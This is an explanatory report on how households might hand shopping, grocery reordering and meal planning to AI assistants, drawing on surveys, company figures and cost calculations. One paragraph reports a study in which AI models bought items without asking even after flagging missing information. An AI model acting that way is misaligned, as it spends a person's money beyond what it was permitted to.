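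Approval also takes time, and too much of it can cancel out what the assistant saves. If an assistant asks the mother to approve ten purchases a week and each takes her a minute, that time is worth $2.50 at $15 an hour, more than the $2 gained from the weekly grocery shop in the basic example. Approving all ten together in one basket would take her much less time.

As a guard against mistakes, approving a purchase is worth the trouble when

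chance of a mistake × share of mistakes that she would catch × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Checking a detergent order costs her 25 cents, and returning a wrong one costs $5. Even if she caught every mistake, approving each order would be worthwhile only if the assistant got more than one in 20 wrong. If it got one in 100 wrong, she would be spending 25 cents to avoid an average loss of 5 cents. Checking a $400 flight that she can't cancel takes five minutes, which costs $1.25, and is worthwhile if there is even a one in 300 chance of a wrong date.

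As assistants improve, it therefore makes less and less sense for people to approve each cheap, returnable purchase, unless they want the final say for its own sake. Even those people may need only a little control. The experiments with adjustable forecasts suggest that a daily message with an undo button might satisfy many of them and take much less of their time.

People differ on which purchases an assistant should make without asking. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people each judged up to 270 imagined purchases, mostly of clothes and hotel rooms. They played the shopper and decided whether an agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. "Ask first" was the most common answer, though participants often disagreed with one another. They became more cautious when the product information was incomplete, the sale was final or the price was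 high for that shopper. The sample is tiny, and two of the 15 participants helped write the paper.

Researchers also gave these decisions to sixteen AI models, telling them that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions. The models went further than people would allow, buying even when they had flagged important information as missing. For now, households can't safely let an assistant decide when to ask.

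Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple program could learn a particular person's limits from 30 to 40 of their answers. At half a minute each, 40 answers take 20 minutes, or $5 worth of time. Handing over the weekly grocery shop would make up for that in less than three weeks. But what the program learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so a family might have to answer new questions for each kind of purchase.

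## Shopping: choosing and buying

Suppose the family's vacuum cleaner breaks. Replacing it takes more thought than reordering detergent, because the parents last bought one eight years ago and prices now range from about $80 to $700. Someone has to realize that the old one is beyond repair, search for models, compare them, choose one, pay, and perhaps return it. AI assistants can help with all of these steps, but so far people use them mostly to search and compare, and very rarely to pay.

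### What people use AI for at each step

Software can help people spot a good time to buy, though they don't need it to notice that a vacuum cleaner has stopped working. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026), 69% of American consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. Finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions tied as the most popular uses.

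Chatbots are well suited to searching for and comparing products. The parents can type that they have thick carpet, two flights of stairs and $250 to spend, and get three models side by side with prices and reviews. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes a March 2026 survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use chatbots and similar tools to answer questions. Researching a product was one of their two most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common.

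Most people ask AI for recommendations but make the decision themselves. In Gartner's survey, at most 11% would let AI make even a low-stakes choice. Similarly, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Deciding what to buy is separate from paying for it. A shopper could spend an hour choosing a vacuum cleaner and then let an agent type in the address and card number. Low use of an AI checkout therefore shows only that people preferred to pay somewhere else, not whether they object to a machine choosing for them.

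Returning purchases is probably the step people would most gladly give up, because it is tedious and few people take pride in it. Returning a pair of shoes was one of the set tasks that 74% of Accenture's respondents would give an agent. Alexa for Shopping answers questions about charges and refunds, and OpenAI's dots can start a refund request, but someone still has to repack the item.

### ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

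The best-known attempt to move payment into a chatbot lasted about six months in its original form. Until September 2025, ChatGPT suggested products and sent people to the shops' websites to buy them, as Kahn (2025) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*. On 29 September, OpenAI added a "Buy" button for American users, including those on the free plan. Shoppers tapped it and confirmed the order, address and card without leaving the chat. The shop handled delivery and returns, and paid OpenAI a small fee.

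OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) stresses that users confirm each step before it happens. On the four-level scale of help, Instant Checkout acted after approval and chose nothing without the shopper's agreement.

The launch offered only products from Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants using Shopify, a company that runs online shops for other businesses, were "coming soon". Press reports put the number that went live at about 12 or about 30. Shoppers could buy only one item at a time, though OpenAI said that baskets with several items would come next.

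By early March 2026, OpenAI was pulling back from checkout inside ChatGPT. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster*, cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that many people browsed for products in ChatGPT but few bought anything there. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that the first version of its checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

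OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Most shops moved to other arrangements. Shopify's merchants got storefronts that open in a browser window inside ChatGPT, and Walmart built a ChatGPT app that links to a customer's Walmart account, loyalty scheme and payment details.

The best conversion figure comes from Daniel Danker, who runs AI products at Walmart. He told Wired that the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) for products sold directly in ChatGPT was a third of the rate for products that required clicking through to Walmart's site. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) repeats the figure.

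Walmart's comparison is useful because everyone in it had started in ChatGPT, so it doesn't compare chatbot users with ordinary shoppers. But Walmart chose which products to sell in the chat, and those may have been harder to sell anywhere. Danker attributed the result to customers' fear of receiving five boxes when they wanted one. Many already had other things in their Walmart basket and didn't want to pay for one item separately.

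The calculation would be similar for the family. Typing in a card number and address takes perhaps two minutes, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour, and someone with a Walmart account already has both stored there. Missing a 10% coupon on a $40 kettle costs $4, eight times as much. A retail executive told Modern Retail in October 2025 that Instant Checkout needed live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up before it was ready, but it never got them.

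Wrong prices and stock levels were another risk, because shops change both constantly and, as Landymore explains, slightly outdated information can make a purchase fail. OpenAI would have had to keep this data current for millions of products from many merchants, and deal with refunds, fraud and sales tax. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists accurate product data among the reported problems, along with signing up merchants, multi-item baskets and loyalty schemes. None of these sources gives the share of orders that failed, so it's unclear how many shoppers ran into errors and how many never tapped "Buy".

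Etsy didn't see many sales through Instant Checkout, even though millions of its items were available. The one-item limit should have mattered less there than at Walmart, because people often buy a vase or a keychain on its own. Etsy did value the visitors that ChatGPT sent to its site. Its spokesperson wasn't surprised by the low sales, since ChatGPT was still a new place to shop.

These results cast further doubt on the 38% of Americans who told Omnisend that they had bought something inside ChatGPT.

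### Amazon's Alexa for Shopping

Amazon added a chatbot to its own online shop, while OpenAI was trying to let people buy from shops through a chatbot. In October 2026 Amazon announced that more than 400 million customers had used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the previous 12 months and that interactions had grown by 570% in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, added that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. Constantin (2026) gives all three figures in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

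The first two figures show that people will use an assistant that is already in a shop they know. They are much weaker evidence about delegation. The 400 million includes anyone who asked a single question in a year. Interactions include requests to change delivery instructions, explain a charge or pause a recurring delivery, so part of the 570% may be customer service that people used to get elsewhere.

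The gap in the third figure could exist even if the assistant had no effect on spending. For example, Amazon might have one group of customers whose orders average $30 and another whose orders average $90. If five in six people who don't use the assistant were in the $30 group, their average order would be $40. People who buy expensive things have more reason to ask for advice, so half of the assistant's users might be in the $90 group. Their average order would then be $60, which is 50% more.

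PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reports that shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases in 2026 expected to spend 46% more than average, and describes them as arriving with bigger budgets. Similarly, users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the average customer.

A consultancy's estimate also suggests that the assistant caused only a small part of the 50%. Wahba cites Kearney's estimate that Amazon's assistant added $12 billion to sales in 2025, or 2% of the total. If the assistant raised each user's order by half, a 2% increase would mean that its users placed only about 4% of orders, which seems too few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different periods and Kearney's is an estimate.

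Amazon could properly test whether its assistant increases spending by hiding it from a random group of customers and comparing their spending with that of other customers. Even if the assistant did increase spending, this would mainly benefit Amazon.

### Muse and the shops that shut it out

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, announced an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat much like a text-message thread, with an agent that is meant to work longer and take more initiative than an ordinary chatbot. People can use Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and each person's agent runs on a separate virtual computer that also holds their data, according to Meta (2026). Muse is free, and Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases the agent makes.

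Meta says shopping is already Muse's top use. That may include people who ask Muse to find a pushchair and then buy it themselves, so it isn't a count of purchases.

Muse opens a shop's ordinary web pages, adds a product to the basket and fills in the forms, as a person would. So it can buy from any shop that doesn't block it, whereas OpenAI had to sign up merchants one by one for Instant Checkout.

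On 20 September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

On 29 October, Jassy told analysts that few customers shopped through outside agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to a retailer directly. He expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use on Amazon, because it already has their past orders, addresses and payment details.

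Jassy has a point about convenience. A customer who can reorder vacuum cleaner bags with one click gains almost nothing from an agent that does the same. But Jassy runs the largest shop that blocks outside agents, and the block makes those agents worse. Muse, for example, can't check whether Amazon sells the parents' vacuum cleaner for $30 less.

Sellers also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Marshal Cohen of the market research company Circana told Modern Retail that a shop wants to show customers its other products, and that handing the customer relationship to an agent would turn the shop into a supplier of commodities. Retailers differ in how much they let agents do. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the television shopping company QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells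 through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Walmart has a compromise in which a shopper picks a product in Google's Gemini and Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, then takes over the basket.

### The 2026 holiday sales

Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, was the first big sales period with both Muse and ChatGPT Wallet available. Companies published both large and tiny figures for AI shopping within days of each other, largely because they were counting different things.

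Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to shops' websites through links in AI services rose 91% from a year earlier and 1,373% from 2024. These figures imply that visits grew nearly eightfold in 2025 and almost doubled in 2026. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy than others, compared with 17% more likely the year before.

People who click through from a chatbot have often already chosen what to buy, so a high conversion rate doesn't show that the chatbot created the sale. These visitors also spent 94% more time on the shops' websites than other visitors and looked at 47% more pages per visit. Buying takes extra pages, which explains some of this, but they still don't seem to be just taking the assistant's first suggestion and paying.

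All this comes from a small share of shoppers. An analysis by the consultancy Bain, which Wahba cites, found that less than 1% of visitors to retailers' websites come from AI assistants. That figure leaves out people who ask a chatbot and then go to a shop on their own. PYMNTS found that about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the latest AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website.

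Purchases by agents were rarer still. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, relays a New York Times report that agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment company Stripe over the four days. Stripe processed about $40 billion in payments over the same days in 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts agents at under 1% of all transactions. Salesforce, a business software company, had predicted before the sales that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in spending worldwide. Such forecasts usually count any purchase in which AI played some part.

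Agent spending has nevertheless grown fast. According to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), it reached 115 times its 1 September level during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. That starting level was tiny, probably tens of thousands of dollars a day across all of Stripe. Travel, including flights and hotels, made up over 40% of the spending before the sales, while retail goods made up 63% on Black Friday.

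Stripe also found that 41% of the people who bought through an agent during the sales were doing so for the first time. The other 59% had done it before, and most of them had probably started that autumn. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, takes this as a sign that people like buying through agents and come back. The figure is the best evidence of repeat use so far, but it doesn't show how many people tried an agent and then stopped. If 10,000 people had tried one by October and only 590 returned for the sales, alongside 410 newcomers, the percentages would be the same.

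Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, counted 197 times as many orders from AI agents on its network as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, Forter, 2026). The table shows which agents placed them.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September–November | How it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Fills in the shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Fills in the shop's own pages |
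| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Through a link agreed with the shop |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Fills in the shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Fills in the shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Through a link agreed with the shop |

In the week Muse launched, only 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary pages. By late November, 80% did. ChatGPT connects to shops using the same technical standard that OpenAI and Stripe built for Instant Checkout, so that part of the project survived, but orders through ordinary pages overtook it.

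People used agents for large purchases as well as small ones. During the sales, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for orders that people placed directly, and over the whole season 28% of agent orders cost $200 or more. In surveys, though, many people would let an agent make only small purchases unsupervised. Supervision probably explains the difference, since someone may pick a $300 coffee machine and have an agent buy it. Agents are also more useful when there is more to compare, and early users may be richer than average.

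### Why agents complete so few purchases

Common explanations for why people don't have AI agents shop for them are that people want to decide for themselves, that the agents have been poor, and that sellers have blocked them. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If people want to decide for themselves, they are likely to use AI heavily for advice but not let it buy for them at any shop, however good the agent becomes. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Product research is among the top uses of chatbots and buying is the least common, and people who reach a shop's website from a chatbot keep browsing. Some people also like shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, calls it "not really a problem to be solved".

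People's preference for deciding themselves doesn't explain their response to Instant Checkout well, however, because shoppers there still chose the product and confirmed every step. Walmart's customers were willing to buy after asking ChatGPT, but they wanted to pay on Walmart's site, together with the rest of their basket.

If poor products were the problem, purchases should fail where the product fits worst and grow once it improves. Walmart's account fits the first prediction and Stripe's growth fits the second. Agents also still make many mistakes. In a test by Visa in autumn 2026, 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the attempts produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

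At that rate, it makes sense for the parents to take advice on the vacuum cleaner and buy it themselves. Suppose choosing one without help takes 90 minutes, worth $22.50 at $15 an hour. A chatbot's shortlist might cut that to 30 minutes, which saves $15. An agent that does everything needs perhaps 15 minutes of instruction, which saves $18.75. But if it buys the wrong one, the parents spend an hour returning it and 90 minutes choosing another, losing time worth $37.50. With a 43% chance of that, the agent saves them less than $3 on average.

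The agent would beat the shortlist only if it got fewer than one purchase in ten wrong. Some failures in Visa's test ended without a purchase, which is less trouble than a return, so the real gap between the agent and the shortlist is smaller. Still, a family's refusal to use such an agent doesn't show whether it is sensibly avoiding mistakes or insists on choosing for itself.

Instant Checkout suited Etsy's goods fairly well, but people still rarely used it to buy them. This is the main evidence against blaming the product. Perhaps few Etsy shoppers had the problem that a Buy button solved.

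If sellers are the obstacle, purchases should appear wherever agents can access shops. This fits with only a dozen or so of the promised million Shopify merchants having gone live, and with most AI-assisted purchases ending on Amazon. The strongest support comes from Muse, which didn't need to sign up shops first. In the week that Forter first detected Muse, agent orders were up 229% on a month earlier.

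Muse's success could owe as much to price and publicity as to access, though. It was free when OpenAI's dots cost at least $100 a month, and Meta could put it in front of everyone who uses WhatsApp. And Walmart cooperated fully with OpenAI but still sold less inside the chat than on its own site.

The explanations also reinforce one another. Landymore suggests that because so few people bought anything in ChatGPT, OpenAI had little reason to do the hard work of keeping prices and stock up to date. Shops that get few sales through agents have little reason to give them access, and agents that can't use the main shops give people a worse deal.

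Instant Checkout's poor product and missing sellers explain more than any wish among shoppers to decide for themselves. That wish probably matters more for agents in general, since most people could now use Muse for free but make very few of their purchases through it. But three months is a short time to change how people shop.

Alexa for Shopping is a better test than any outside agent of whether people want an assistant to buy things for them. It has access to Amazon's whole store, the customer's card and years of past orders, so if few customers let it buy for them, lack of access to shops can't be the reason. If they ask it about vacuum cleaners and then press the ordinary buy button themselves, they probably want advice and little more. Amazon's published totals don't separate those questions from purchases. A much better measure would compare the number of vacuum cleaners that Alexa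 for Shopping bought on customers' instructions with the number that customers bought themselves after asking it for advice.

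## Repeat orders of groceries and household supplies

The family replaces its vacuum cleaner about every eight years, but it buys the same unscented detergent every six weeks. Repeat orders like the detergent seem the easiest purchases to hand over to an AI assistant, because the parents chose the product long ago, returning a wrong bottle takes about $5 worth of time, and hardly anyone enjoys buying detergent.

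Everyday essentials make up a large part of online shopping. PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* quotes Andy Jassy as saying that they were one in three items Amazon sold in the United States in 2025. Amazon reports that they were 49 of the 50 most often reordered products in rural areas with same-day delivery.

People seem fairly willing to let AI handle repeat orders. Martechvibe's *54% of AI Shoppers Favour Brand-Built AI Experiences* reports a survey in which 43% of parents and 31% of people without children would let AI reorder household essentials automatically. Gartner found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, but someone who reorders a product has already made that decision.

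In a Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Tax Returns, Buying Toilet Paper And Other Tasks*, 21% of Generation Z respondents said they would hand shopping for common household goods to a personalised AI agent if they could. Libby Rodney of Harris thinks young people are tired of sorting real reviews from fake ones and comparing nearly identical products. That is a good reason to want help with a first purchase, but people don't need to read reviews to reorder their usual detergent.

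*AI Is Rewriting the Grocery Journey* (2026), a marketing report, gives a higher figure, with 59% of 600 American adults comfortable with AI choosing, ordering and delivering products by itself. But nine in ten respondents already used AI tools regularly, so they were not typical shoppers.

### Reordering without AI

The gain from handing over a task depends on how much work the task takes now. Suppose the family regularly buys ten products that keep for months, such as detergent, bin bags, toilet paper and dishwasher tablets. The table gives rough guesses of how long it takes to restock them all, and values that time at $15 an hour.

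| How the family restocks | Minutes a month | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for each product | 30 | $7.50 |
| Reorders a saved basket | 6 | $1.50 |
| Subscribes, and sometimes skips or moves a delivery | 3 | $0.75 |
| Lets an AI assistant order, and glances at the receipts | 2 | $0.50 |

A saved basket, which needs no AI, saves the family $6 a month. Moving from subscriptions to an AI assistant saves another 25 cents.

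Subscriptions are also common. Amazon has offered Subscribe & Save since 2007, and MediaPost reports that 41 million Americans use subscribe-and-save plans. That is about 15% of adults, more than twice the 6% who told Radial last winter that they had ever ordered through an AI assistant.

The main problem with subscriptions is that they deliver on fixed dates, while a family does more laundry in some months than in others. An assistant could in principle predict when the detergent will run out, but keeping a spare bottle, at a one-time cost of about $12, works nearly as well.

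AI assistants are more useful when plans change. Amazon says customers can ask Alexa for Shopping to skip a delivery or move it to every three months, which is quicker than finding the right settings page. It can also do things an ordinary subscription can't, such as adding sunscreen to the basket only if the price falls to $10 and the customer hasn't bought any in two months.

Such instructions could save more money than time. If the family spends $60 a month on supplies, paying 10% less would save $6. However, subscriptions usually come with a discount already, so the family gains only what it saves beyond that discount. To get the extra saving, it might have to accept another brand or wait for a sale, which would mean letting the assistant make choices as well as reorder.

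### Voice ordering and Dash buttons

Companies tried to make reordering effortless well before chatbots could shop. Smart speakers, for example, let people order by speaking. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) summarizes an August 2018 report by the technology news site The Information, which found that about 2% of Alexa speakers had been used to buy something from Amazon so far that year and that 90% of the people who tried it didn't try again. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered no others.

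The figures came from two people briefed on Amazon's internal data, according to SlashGear's *Just 2% Of Alexa Users Tried To Buy Stuff With Voice* (2018). SlashGear describes the 2% as a share of users, and Quartz as a share of speakers. If each of the roughly 50 million devices in homes had one owner, 2% would be a million buyers, of whom only 100,000 would have ordered again.

Surveys from the time had very different results. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* cites a 2017 survey in which 19% of consumers had bought something through a virtual assistant within a year, and a 2018 survey in which more than 70% of smart speaker owners had bought something through their device within three months. MarTech found it very difficult to reconcile these with the internal figures. It also cites Amazon's claim that Prime members bought one Alexa-only deal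 per second during its 2016 sale. That is only about 86,000 purchases a day, which a small minority of owners could have made.

Some respondents may have counted other things as purchases, such as checking on their online orders. Business Insider reports from the same leak that about 20% of owners used Alexa for this. The 70% figure looks especially doubtful because YouGov found in 2025 that only 14% of Americans who used digital assistants used them for shopping.

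Dash buttons, which Amazon introduced in 2015, made ordering even simpler. Each $5 wireless button was tied to one brand. A customer could stick one to the washing machine and press it to reorder detergent when it ran low. Amazon stopped selling the buttons in early 2019 and stopped accepting orders through them that August.

Amazon said it withdrew the Dash buttons because customers had moved on to other easy ways of reordering, such as appliances that order their own supplies. A Munich court also ruled in January 2019 that the buttons broke German consumer law, partly because shoppers didn't see the price when they pressed. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that people dislike automatic ordering, but it does suggest that saving a few more seconds on an order matters little to them, since a Dash button took about as little effort as any AI assistant could.

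### What people ask voice assistants to do now

About one in three American adults had a smart speaker in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*, 2026). Many more have an assistant on their phone or in their car. The table shows what people used assistants for in two YouGov surveys. The British survey is reported in *30% of Brits use digital assistants daily*.

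| Task | American users, 2025 | British daily users, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 59% | 62% |
| Music | 51% | 67% |
| Timers and alarms | 40% | 49% |
| Controlling devices in the home | 19% | 28% |
| Shopping | 14% | 13%, including recipes |

Shopping may include asking about a price or adding milk to a list, so the share who order by voice is probably even lower. Among Americans who didn't use an assistant, 19% mentioned privacy and 42% saw no need for one, which supports the view that people don't want the help. Users complained most often that the assistant didn't understand them (27%), which supports the view that the products haven't been good enough.

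Most of these people were using older assistants. Amazon released Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. A month later, Amazon's Moz Thomas told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that customers completed three times as many purchases on their devices as with the classic Alexa, and that interactions were still growing after the novelty should have worn off.

A better assistant seems to lead to more orders. But Amazon didn't say how many purchases people made before, so three times as many could still be few. The first people to get Alexa+ may also have been keener shoppers than other customers. Music was still the benefit that Alexa+ customers used most.

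### Forty items for the week

Grocery orders are different because a family buys mostly the same things each week, but rarely exactly the same ones. If the parents ask an assistant to repeat last week's order of 40 items, most of the items will probably be right, but a few won't be.

Copying the previous shopping list is quick and needs no AI, but an assistant also has to work out what is left in the cupboard. It has a record that the family bought rice three weeks ago, but not that the father used most of it on Sunday. According to Thomas, Alexa+ already flags ingredients that it predicts people still have, though it bases this on past orders. A wrong guess does more harm with spinach, which gets thrown away if there is too much, than with rice, which keeps.

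An assistant can't tell from past grocery orders that a friend who can't eat nuts is coming to dinner on Friday. Someone has to tell it or let it read their calendar and messages.

A family might buy bananas every week but want yellow ones for tonight and green ones for Thursday's lunchboxes. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, lets shoppers specify how ripe they want their bananas (Axios, *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping*, 2026), but a person in the shop still picks them out.

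Prices change too. If strawberries have gone from $4 to $7, the parents might skip them in an ordinary week but still buy them for Friday's dessert. They might also wonder whether other people are paying $7. Sacra's *Instacart ends item price tests* describes how grocers using Instacart could show similar shoppers different prices for the same product, a practice Instacart has since ended.

Substitutions are the hardest part, because some come up after the parents have approved the basket. Instacart has stock information from nearly 100,000 stores, and its assistant adds only products that are in stock, but someone else may take the last packet of gluten-free pasta before the order is picked. Any milk can replace the usual milk, but it would be better to deliver no pasta than to replace the gluten-free kind with ordinary pasta. In Instacart's *Q2 2026 Maplebear Inc Earnings Call* (2026),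 chief executive Chris Rogers said that a new model takes customers' diets into account when suggesting replacements. That should prevent the worst mistakes, provided the assistant has information about the diet.

Perhaps 32 of the 40 items need only a glance and the other eight need some thought. If a glance takes five seconds and each of the other items takes 40, checking takes eight minutes, the same as in the basic grocery example. The eight items that need thought take two-thirds of that time, and a saved basket doesn't help with them.

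An assistant saves people time on checking only if they believe what it tells them. In another Gartner survey, from late 2025, 54% of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. Among Americans who expect to use buying agents, 53% would want to approve purchases even under $100, according to EMARKETER. Nearly every order of household supplies would be under $100, though the weekly grocery shop would not always be.

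### Groceries inside chatbots

In December 2025, Instacart became the first company to offer a full checkout within its own app in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's (2025) example, a user asks for help with apple pie ingredients, signs in to Instacart and gets a basket from local shops to review. They can pay without leaving the chat, and an Instacart worker collects the groceries. Three months later, OpenAI pulled back from Instant Checkout in general.

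Neither company appears to have published how many grocery baskets people completed in ChatGPT in 2026. The supermarket group Albertsons still saw enough promise in ChatGPT shopping to offer it to Safeway customers from August, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026).

Adams, an Instacart vice president, reports in *From idea to your cart in seconds* that orders placed with the assistant in Instacart's own app are larger on average than the usual $113. PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 June. Rogers repeated the claim on Instacart's earnings call, when the usual order had reached $115, and said that customers were using the assistant to restock essentials as well as to plan meals.

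Instacart takes the larger orders as a sign that people find the assistant useful for their weekly shop. But as with Alexa for Shopping, the difference may only reflect who uses it, since people who need just milk and eggs have little reason to open the assistant. The company didn't say how much larger the orders were, how many people placed them or how many came back.

Use of AI for groceries was still low in June 2026. In a Harris poll of 2,059 American adults that Instacart paid for, 8% used AI for meal planning or grocery shopping, although more than two-thirds were interested in an assistant that could help. Adams attributes the gap to the lack of the right product. This latent-demand explanation comes from a company with a product to sell, and Instacart had already been available in ChatGPT for six months. *AI Is Rewriting the Grocery Journey* had put use at 68% the previous December,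 but it counted anyone who had ever used AI for help with groceries.

These grocery assistants generally stop at preparing the basket. Uber Eats launched one in February 2026 that uses past orders to turn a photo of a shopping list into a basket. The shopper can then change brands and quantities. Instacart's assistant doesn't finalise anything without the customer.

Instacart has begun testing ads in its AI shopping assistant, Clementine, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026). Ads might help someone looking for a new pasta sauce, but a family reordering its usual detergent gains nothing from them and may have to check more carefully that the usual one is in the basket.

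### Which orders an assistant can place alone

Full delegation suits products that keep for months, that the household always buys in the same version, and that cost little to replace if something goes wrong, such as bin bags, toilet paper and dishwasher tablets. The family could give an assistant a maximum price for each and never approve an order again. The daughter's detergent also qualifies, but only if the assistant isn't allowed to substitute another kind.

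AI assistants add least to repeat orders, because subscriptions already handle them. Low use of AI agents to buy items such as bin bags wouldn't show that people dislike automation, because millions automated these purchases years ago and others just keep a spare roll.

Fresh food and the weekly shop leave more work for an assistant to take over, but the family still has to answer some questions and check the result. The most useful assistant would fill in the 32 routine items and ask only about the eight awkward ones. If it could also settle four of those correctly, perhaps because someone had told it about Friday's guest, the family would save another 2 minutes and 40 seconds a week. That is worth about $3 a month, twelve times the gain from replacing the family's subscriptions with AI.

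## Meal planning and keeping a household organised

Before the family can order its 40 items, someone has to plan the week's meals. AI assistants should suit this task because it requires no physical work or payment, and many people already use them for it. But meal planning involves more than finding recipes, and assistants do some parts of it much better than others.

### What mental load consists of

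The best-known study of mental load, the thinking behind household chores, is sociologist Allison Daminger's *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019). Daminger interviewed both partners in 35 college-educated married couples with young children. Each person first kept a 24-hour record of every decision unrelated to work, such as what to make for dinner or which dishwasher to buy.

Daminger sorted hundreds of examples into four kinds of work: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them and monitoring the result. One mother noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each morning (anticipating). She asked other parents for advice and compared clocks that turn green when a child may get up (identifying options). She bought one (deciding), then checked whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

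In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall. Women did most of the anticipating and monitoring, while couples more often split the search for options and usually decided together. Daminger writes in Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* that when couples chose a daycare centre, the woman nearly always started the search and made a shortlist, then invited her husband to tour the finalists and share the decision.

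The couples were well off and mostly white or Asian, so their habits may not be typical, but a larger survey found a similar pattern. The 322 mothers of young children in *Cognitive household labor* reported doing more than their partners on 28 of 30 household tasks. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the partners did 36% of the physical work and 27% of the thinking. Taking out the garbage was the only task for which fathers did more of both. These are the mothers' estimates, and fathers might give different ones. But *Beyond Time* (2025), which has data from both partners in 415 couples, also found that they shared mental load unequally and differed in how much they recognised it.

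In the survey, mothers who did more of the household thinking also reported more stress, depression and burnout, so mental load might be the most valuable thing for an assistant to relieve. The survey can't show that the thinking caused these problems, though. Researchers also use "mental load" loosely. According to *Mental load in women and mothers*, it sometimes means the work itself and sometimes the resulting burden.

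### A week of dinners

The table applies Daminger's four parts to the family's weeknight dinners. This week, the plan has to account for the usual diets, half a cabbage in the fridge, the father's late meeting on Wednesday, and a visit on Friday from the friend who can't eat nuts.

| Part of the work | What it involves this week | What an assistant can take over | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
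| Anticipating | Noticing the cabbage, the meeting and the guest | Spotting the meeting, if it can read the father's calendar | Telling it about the cabbage and the guest |
| Identifying options | Finding dinners without gluten or meat, one of which uses up the cabbage | Nearly all of it, in seconds | Reading the suggestions |
| Deciding | Choosing five dinners and giving each one a day | Drafting the week | Approving the draft, or changing it |
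| Monitoring | Defrosting the beans, noticing that nobody ate the lentils, replanning if the meeting moves | Reminders, and a new plan on request | Noticing what went wrong and reporting it |

An assistant is most useful for identifying options, a task that the couples in Daminger's study often already shared. It helps much less with anticipating needs and monitoring results, which fell mainly on women and are the hardest parts to schedule.

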